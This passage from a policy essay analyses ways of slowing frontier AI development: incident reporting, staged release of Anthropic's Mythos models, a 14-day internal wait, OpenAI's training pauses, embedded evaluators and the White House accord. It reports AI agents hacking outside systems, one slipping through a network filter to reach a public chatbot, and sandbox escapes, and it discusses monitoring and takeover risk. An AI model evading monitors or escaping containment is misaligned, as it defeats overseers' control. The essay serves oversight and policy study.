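where *p* is the chance that the developer reports the incident and *q* the chance that a report leads to a halt. Suppose that developers report 80% of serious incidents, that a quarter of reports lead to a halt, and that a halt lasts 60 days and reduces the company's progress by half. Ignoring any rebound, the expected delay is six days. Perfect reporting would increase it by a day and a half, whereas doubling the share of reports that lead to a halt would add six days. These numbers are invented, but so far AI laws have done much more about *p* than about *q*. And if only one company halts, its rivals continue.

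Investigations have begun in both the US and Europe. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

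The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month. The companies could argue that the AI Act's exemption for some research covers tests like these, and some lawyers think it does, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

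Liability is still mostly a threat. Neither inquiry is known to have produced a fine or an order by early December, and a $1 million fine under the state laws would be at most 0.2% of revenue for a company large enough to fall under New York's law. Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs models. Those changes could delay a release, but they could also just improve security around the same research, which would make AI safer without slowing its development.

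A change of opinion can have a larger effect. Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl and had closed all its reactors by 1990. Something similar, though much weaker, may have started with AI. In the weeks before the September agreement between Washington and Beijing, calls for stricter regulation grew among people in both technology and politics. The summer's incidents probably contributed, but so did rapid progress in AI and worries about jobs. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer after the November elections, concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

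However, incidents must be publicized to affect public opinion, and confidential registries provide little publicity. Italians voted after a widely publicized accident. The Hugging Face attack also had its effect through published investigations and news reports.

### Does reporting punish candour?

Companies and some safety researchers worry that developers who admit to incidents will suffer for it, while those who look less carefully or say nothing will not. Anthropic published a list of its own models' misbehaviour on 9 October and faced demands for its executives' testimony later that month. The FTC's inquiry began before the list appeared, so the list didn't cause it, but other companies may still conclude that disclosing incidents is risky. The European inquiries also concern events that the two companies had disclosed.

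In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of an ambiguous instruction and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then offered immunity to pilots who reported their errors, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

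NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports. NASA removes the names from reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents to investigators immediately.

Nuclear power has a similar division. American operators must report significant faults to their regulator, which publishes the reports. After the Three Mile Island accident, they also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they confidentially share information about problems and inspect each other's plants. The accident had taught them that someone has to study the reports. Eighteen months earlier, the type of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, where operators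 made a similar mistake about the cooling water. The regulator and the manufacturer knew about the Ohio incident, but no effective warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Policymakers could apply this arrangement to AI. Developers would have to report any incident that affected outsiders, as both of the July cases did, and would get some legal protection for reporting near misses that stayed inside the company. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so an engineer at one developer could often guess which rival a report described.

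Protecting people who report incidents would also make a registry less likely to slow development. The FAA promises not to punish pilots who report so that airlines can find faults and keep flying, and flying became safer and far more common after 1976. An AI registry built the same way would probably collect more incidents and lead to fewer penalties. Engineers would fix problems sooner, which might speed up some projects. A government that wants incidents to slow AI development would need a separate rule, written in advance, for which kinds of incident require a halt and who can order one.

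## Staged release and waiting periods

A developer can hold a new model back before anything goes wrong, rather than only reporting incidents afterward. A staged release limits who outside the company may use the model, usually starting with a few trusted customers. During a waiting period, the company restricts what its own staff may do with the model, in particular whether they may use it to build the next one. A company can adopt either measure without the other, though people easily confuse them because both involve a delay.

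A staged release reduces misuse because criminals without access can't use the model, and the developer gains time to improve its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Meanwhile, the company's researchers can use the model to write code and design experiments for its successor. This internal use matters more as AI does more of the work. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, according to a summary by Fudan University. Before early 2025, the share was in single digits. In May 2026, only about 50 outside organisations could use the company's strongest model.

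Restricting a release could even speed up research, because serving customers takes chips that researchers could use. The hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's disclosure proposal spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 21% on customers. If it gave researchers all the chips that serve customers, their compute would grow by a third and, under the square-root rule, research would go about 15% faster. The real effect would be much smaller, since a company that withholds its newest model keeps selling the older ones, and lost revenue eventually means fewer chips. A staged release is more likely to slow the companies behind the leader, because they can't train their own models on the outputs of a model they can't use.

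### From GPT-2 to company safety frameworks

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published a copy of about the same size as the full model.

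OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. This could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Research continued throughout, and in May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2.

In 2023 the leading AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated the risk a model posed after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could not release a model rated high but could keep developing it, and had to stop development only if the rating was critical.

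The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can revise them. Anthropic's includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in autumn 2026 it had reached this threshold. Staged release would not address that risk, because the risk comes from use inside the company.

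### Project Glasswing

The best-documented staged release of 2026 involved a class of Anthropic models called Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, describes the first of them, Mythos Preview, as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

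| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos-class models |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic |
| April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| Later in June | The public, with stronger safeguards against hacking |
| October | Vetted security teams, in three tiers, with fewer requests blocked |

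The dates for February and the public release come from a list of costly safety decisions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted in October, as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Some restrictions remained after the public release. Anthropic's generally available models still block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals have to apply for versions that block less (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic, 2026). By October, the limits applied to a kind of use and no longer to the whole model.

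The partners used the time mainly to find flaws. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

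Six months later, the gap between findings and fixes was wider. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some of the findings were duplicates or mistakes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

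The ledger misses many repairs, since Mozilla's 271 alone are more than the ledger's total. Even so, the open-source results suggest that having more people to write and check patches would have helped more than a longer head start, because delay helps little when the work it is meant to allow depends on a few overloaded volunteers.

The head start ended sooner than Anthropic seems to have expected. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, six months after the launch of Glasswing and four months after the prediction. A single rival that comes close on one skill falls short of the many comparable models Anthropic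 predicted, but attackers need only one such model.

Glasswing had no visible effect on the pace of Anthropic's own research. By 10 November the company had gone from Mythos Preview through Mythos 5 and 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Nothing in the programme kept Mythos from Anthropic's researchers, so the loss must have been in its lead over what competitors were selling, not in months of research.

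The American government has also restricted who may use a model. Around the time of the public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An order like that affects research only if it covers the company's own foreign employees.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before letting researchers use that model to make later ones more capable. Safety and security staff may use it during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an edition of his technology newsletter.

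A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code that filters training data, as it has for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen. He proposes a waiting period to limit how far along this spectrum companies go.

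He wants Congress to require a much longer wait than the one Anthropic has adopted. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Lifland and colleagues' plan of August 2026 had a wait of about nine months, which at the current pace would leave researchers working with a model at least two generations old.

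Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and it delayed the full internal deployment of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Of these two steps, only the delay in internal deployment can directly slow the company's research. Anthropic also postponed its next training run.

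### How much a wait slows the cycle

The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive and how much research continues in the meantime. Suppose that without a wait a company trains a new frontier model every *C* days. Under the rule it waits *W* days before using the model for research, and until then its research goes at a fraction *f* of the speed the new model would allow. Each cycle then takes (1 − *f*)*W* days longer, so that

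slowdown = (1 − *f*)*W* / (*C* + (1 − *f*)*W*)

With a new model every four months, *C* is about 120 days. If all capabilities research stopped during the wait, *f* would be zero, and a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days. That is a slowdown of about a tenth, the most the rule could achieve at this pace.

Research won't stop, because people will keep working with help from the previous model. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed over a year. If three generations of models produced that doubling, each made research about 26% faster, since 1.26³ ≈ 2. Researchers who must wait for the new model therefore work at 1/1.26, or 79%, of the speed they could have reached with it. The next table shows the results, including the delay from keeping the rule in force for a year.

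| Wait | If research stops | If the new model doubles research speed | If the new model adds 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% slower, 38 days | 6% slower, 20 days | 2% slower, 9 days |
| 60 days | 33% slower, 122 days | 20% slower, 73 days | 9% slower, 34 days |
| 90 days | 43% slower, 156 days | 27% slower, 100 days | 13% slower, 49 days |

The last column is closest to Anthropic's recent experience, but even it may overstate the effect of the wait. It attributes all of the company's acceleration to AI, though more compute and staff probably explain some of it. Researchers can also spend the two weeks preparing experiments for the new model to run on day 15, which would be a small rebound. And if the company already tests a model for a week or two before giving its researchers full access, the wait may add no delay.

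The four-month cycle is a round number. The three Mythos versions that followed the Preview came out over about seven months, or roughly one every ten weeks. If each advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait could slow the cycle by up to 17%, but some may have been smaller updates that would not trigger the rule.

A waiting period has more effect as development speeds up. If AI could one day design and train its successor in 30 days, and older models were too weak to contribute, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about a third and a 60-day wait by two thirds. Even if building the next model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait 6 and a 90-day wait 4. Amodei can therefore reasonably call it a speed limit. It has little effect at today's speed and more in the runaway process he is worried about. A cap on research compute causes most of its delay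 early on, so the two measures complement each other.

### Is 14 days too short?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to

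6 × 14 = 84 days

He considers this estimate generous because it assumes no progress during the waits and because he suspects that six generations is too many. The table supports his first reason. If research continued at 79% of full speed, the six waits would gain about 17 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days each would gain 12 to 18 months if there were no progress during them, and about two and a half to four months if research continued at 79% of full speed.

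Häggström's main objection is moral. He argues that a company that believes it might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and that Anthropic should stop building such models altogether. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

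In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the strategy behind the announcement. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". But he supports Amodei's call for regulation in addition to legal liability, and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, which makes competition with China a poor excuse for a very short wait.

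Competition between American companies is a better explanation. Amodei writes that they are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days on its own could lose much of its lead. Its wait would then delay the world's most advanced AI only until a competitor passed it. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals on the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that these concern shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI may become. She reports no commitment from OpenAI to wait.

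Amodei defends the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen them. The critics are right about the size of the delay, and the figure seems to reflect what the company could tolerate more than any estimate of what safety requires. A trial could still be useful if it settles practical questions, such as which models count and which research has to stop, before Congress writes a law. For that, Anthropic would have to publish what it learns, including which projects had to wait and for how long.

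### Confirming that the wait was kept

The public has almost no way to check whether employees observe a waiting period before using a new model. Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model, but they can't see when it finished training or what employees did with it next. A researcher who uses a new model a week early leaves traces only in the company's own records.

Those records should be enough for an auditor with access to them. Compute logs would show when training ended. Usage logs would show which employees and AI agents sent requests to the new model in the next 14 days, and which projects they were working on. If Anthropic labels merged code with the version of Claude that wrote it, the auditor could also search for code the new model contributed before the 14 days were up. Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme would already collect much of this. With three frontier models a year,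 an auditor would have to examine only 42 days of activity, and the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could do this without a new law. To find out whether the rule actually constrained staff, the evaluators could look for experiments that had been scheduled and then postponed.

The rule's wording will cause more problems than the logs. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, so it could classify a strong model as a minor update. The 14 days begin after training, but staff might use a nearly finished version before then. The line between safety and capabilities research is also as unclear here as it is under a compute cap. Anthropic could reduce this ambiguity by publishing the start and end dates of each wait and its reason for exempting any frontier model. This would take little effort and give employees specific claims to dispute if they knew they were false.

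## Company pauses and the White House accord of 2026

When Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait, he also announced a longer delay in training the company's next model. By then people had been asking AI companies to pause for more than three years. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies didn't quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

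No company paused and no government intervened. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a six-month pause might not have disrupted its work much. Google, which announced in May that it was training its Gemini models, would have had more work to stop.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little about controlling more capable ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time. The EU's duties for the most capable models, for example, began only in August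 2025.

Later in 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposed that developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. The paper described four versions: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share one auditor and all pause if a model failed its tests, or be required by law to pause. Every pause in 2026 was voluntary, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

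### The employees' statement

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Leicht and Singer report that it had nearly 1,400 signatories by mid-September.

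The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Critics quickly accused them of naivety about China and of seeking rules that would suit their own companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics also complained that the industry was asking the government to stop work that it could stop itself. This complaint has some force, since several signatories help run the companies concerned. The signatories replied that competition puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

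### Three pauses in four months

OpenAI stopped some of its work within weeks of the statement, and Anthropic postponed a training run that autumn.

| | OpenAI, announced 18 August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, announced 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | One training run, then most work with the strongest models | The start of training for the next frontier model, for at least six weeks |
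| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | ChatGPT and developers' access to released models | Other research and all current products |
| Who could check | No known outside checker | No known outside checker | Possibly the evaluators inside Anthropic |
| Later models | Astra slowed, by an unknown amount | One run abandoned; no release known to be late | Next generation probably later |

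The July break-in at Hugging Face and an unreleased model, Astra, led to OpenAI's first pause. Astra seemed able to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's safety framework requires a pause. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. During the two-week pause, staff strengthened the company's research computer systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses. OpenAI then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber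 risks*. Many projects involving Astra or hacking also stayed paused until they met stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later releases (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. By November, OpenAI had released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

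The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. 刘 reports that it adds about 20% to the compute used by the model activity it covers. If OpenAI monitored all its research this way, the same chips would provide 100/120, or 83%, as much compute for the research itself. Under the square-root rule, research would go about 9% slower, a loss of roughly a month each year. The actual loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does.

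In September a gap in OpenAI's security led to the second pause. An AI agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet when it found a way through the network filter and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The attack on Hugging Face had lasted several days, so OpenAI seems to have improved its monitoring since July.

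OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, counted from the incident on 20 September. The wider pause seems to have lasted only about six days, starting on 25 September, judging by Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

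Even if the two pauses, of 14 and 11 days, had stopped all progress at OpenAI, they would have delayed it by only 25 days. At METR's doubling time of 110 days, that delay would make the time horizon of OpenAI's best model about 15% shorter on a given date. Unless the largest run stayed on hold for long, the actual effect was probably much smaller, because other research continued.

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed making such stops more systematic. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This requirement could slow development if someone outside the company had the power to reject the documents.

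### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

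*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the pause delayed every later step by six weeks, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model on a given date would be about 23% shorter than without the pause.

Anthropic will probably make up some of that delay, because the postponement covers only pretraining and the rest of its research and development can continue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). If algorithms become two to six times as efficient each year, six more weeks of research will let the January run get 8 to 23% more from the same compute. The model will arrive later but be slightly better than one started in November. Moving 100 people to safety work should reduce this gain, though by how much depends on how many people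 remain on other research.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false public claim. As with the 14-day wait, an outside evaluator could settle the question using the company's earlier schedule and its compute logs.

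### Amodei's plan and the embedded evaluators

Amodei published his September essay shortly before OpenAI's second pause. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

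1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan. A few days earlier, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said laboratories might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable. But Leicht and Singer noted that the industry hadn't settled whether to limit the capabilities of models, the share of compute for research, or something else.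 In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed joint action by companies and governments but left detailed proposals on pacing for later.

Embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Leicht explains that to do this they need access to internal models, logs and staff communications. Evaluators would make a pause more credible, and a company might be more willing to wait if it knew that its competitors were waiting too. But like incident reports, their findings slow development only if someone acts on them.

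Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American regulator, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. They have a legal right to see the banks' records, and the agency can fine a bank or restrict its business. Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, objects that bank supervision works only because the government requires it. A company can dismiss an evaluator it has invited. He also expects evaluators who earn much less than Anthropic's staff to start applying for jobs there, and thinks the likely result is closer to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts, than to bank supervision.

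Legal power doesn't guarantee success either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. For its report on Anthropic's research, METR saw a great deal that outsiders could not, but because of the company's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement. This makes the evaluators' independence especially important.

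More broadly, Karpf objects to companies deciding how fast the industry moves. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the company's stock market debut. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

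Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism. He now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, along with testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants it to block the training or release of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. A law of this kind would take the final decision away from Anthropic. Until Congress passes one, Karpf is right that Anthropic can change its commitments whenever they become inconvenient. It did so in February 2026, when it weakened a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

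### The White House accord

The American government chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the companies agreed on in early December.

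| Commitment | Purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; meet minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal safety team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
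| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets a deadline of 31 December for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the deadline even if the auditor took two years to report. Each company also sets its own minimum standards and could set them low enough to pass. If a company publicly promised an audit and then didn't hold one, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the promise as deceptive, but any penalty would be for misleading the public and would not stop any training.

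The accord does not require companies to train fewer models or wait between them. It could cause a delay if an auditor found a serious problem and the board stopped a training run until staff had fixed it. OpenAI did something similar in September without an accord. The main benefit may be that all six companies will have some of the staff and procedures a stricter law would need.

The administration prefers self-policing partly because it thinks a slowdown would help China. Days before the signing, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was leading China "by a lot". His adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", and the signatories left room for a future law. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the ceremony that OpenAI executives had dismissed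 internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which weakened the case for self-policing.

### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Any company may slow down on its own, but a joint pause could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, the Justice Department or their customers could sue them.

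A good motive might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. That case involved delaying a safety improvement, whereas a joint AI pause would delay something its supporters consider dangerous. A court might treat the two differently, but companies can't be sure of that in advance.

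Companies can jointly lobby Congress for a law requiring each of them to pause. Such a law would make a private agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. But an administration opposed to slowing down could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Leicht notes that some people think the president could do this.

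Existing law gives the government little power of its own to set the pace of AI development. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on AI capabilities. A president who used an emergency power for this purpose would probably face a long court case, so a dependable national limit would need a new law.

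A law would also bind companies that stay out of the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which train large models of their own, are not among its six signatories. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

An American law would still not cover Chinese companies. Singer attributes Beijing's "fearmongering" response to the September calls partly to a fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy, and thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Each government can also use the other as a reason to continue. Trump says that slowing down would give up the American lead, and Chinese officials can take this as evidence that American calls for restraint are not serious.

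### Does pausing alone only give up the lead?

Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses alone does not make the world safer. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's position, such a company would fall behind technically and commercially while its competitors carried on. A meaningful pause would therefore have to include well-funded laboratories in several countries, all under the same conditions and with effective verification.

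This is a good argument against stopping indefinitely but a weaker one against stopping for a few weeks. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which still leaves room for a six-week delay. OpenAI paused twice and remained one of the leading developers.

One of the commenters on StanislavKrym's post uses invented numbers to explain why a careful company might continue. Suppose AI turns out well with a probability of 80% if the careful company gets there first and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping for good would then reduce the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Now suppose that a short pause lets the careful company improve its own odds to 82%, but that there is a probability *p* that it loses the lead as a result. The overall chance becomes

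82% × (1 − *p*) + 60% × *p*

which is better than 80% if *p* is below about 9%. A short pause can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody joins it, provided that the company uses the time well and is unlikely to lose its lead.

The calculation also assumes that the company is right to think it is more careful than its competitors. Its competitors may believe the same about themselves, which would give every company a reason to keep going, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause.

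## Export controls on chips and local limits on data centres

By cutting off supplies, a government can slow an AI developer that has not agreed to pause. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China. Some American towns and counties have also blocked new data centres, mostly because of concerns about electricity bills, water use and noise.

### American chip controls since 2022

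In August 2022 American officials privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell two of its best products, the A100 and H100, to China. Weeks later the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In October 2022 general rules followed, covering advanced chips, the machines that make them and products for supercomputers. They also restricted Americans from helping some Chinese chip factories (Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025)).

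The Commerce Department has changed the rules many times since. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
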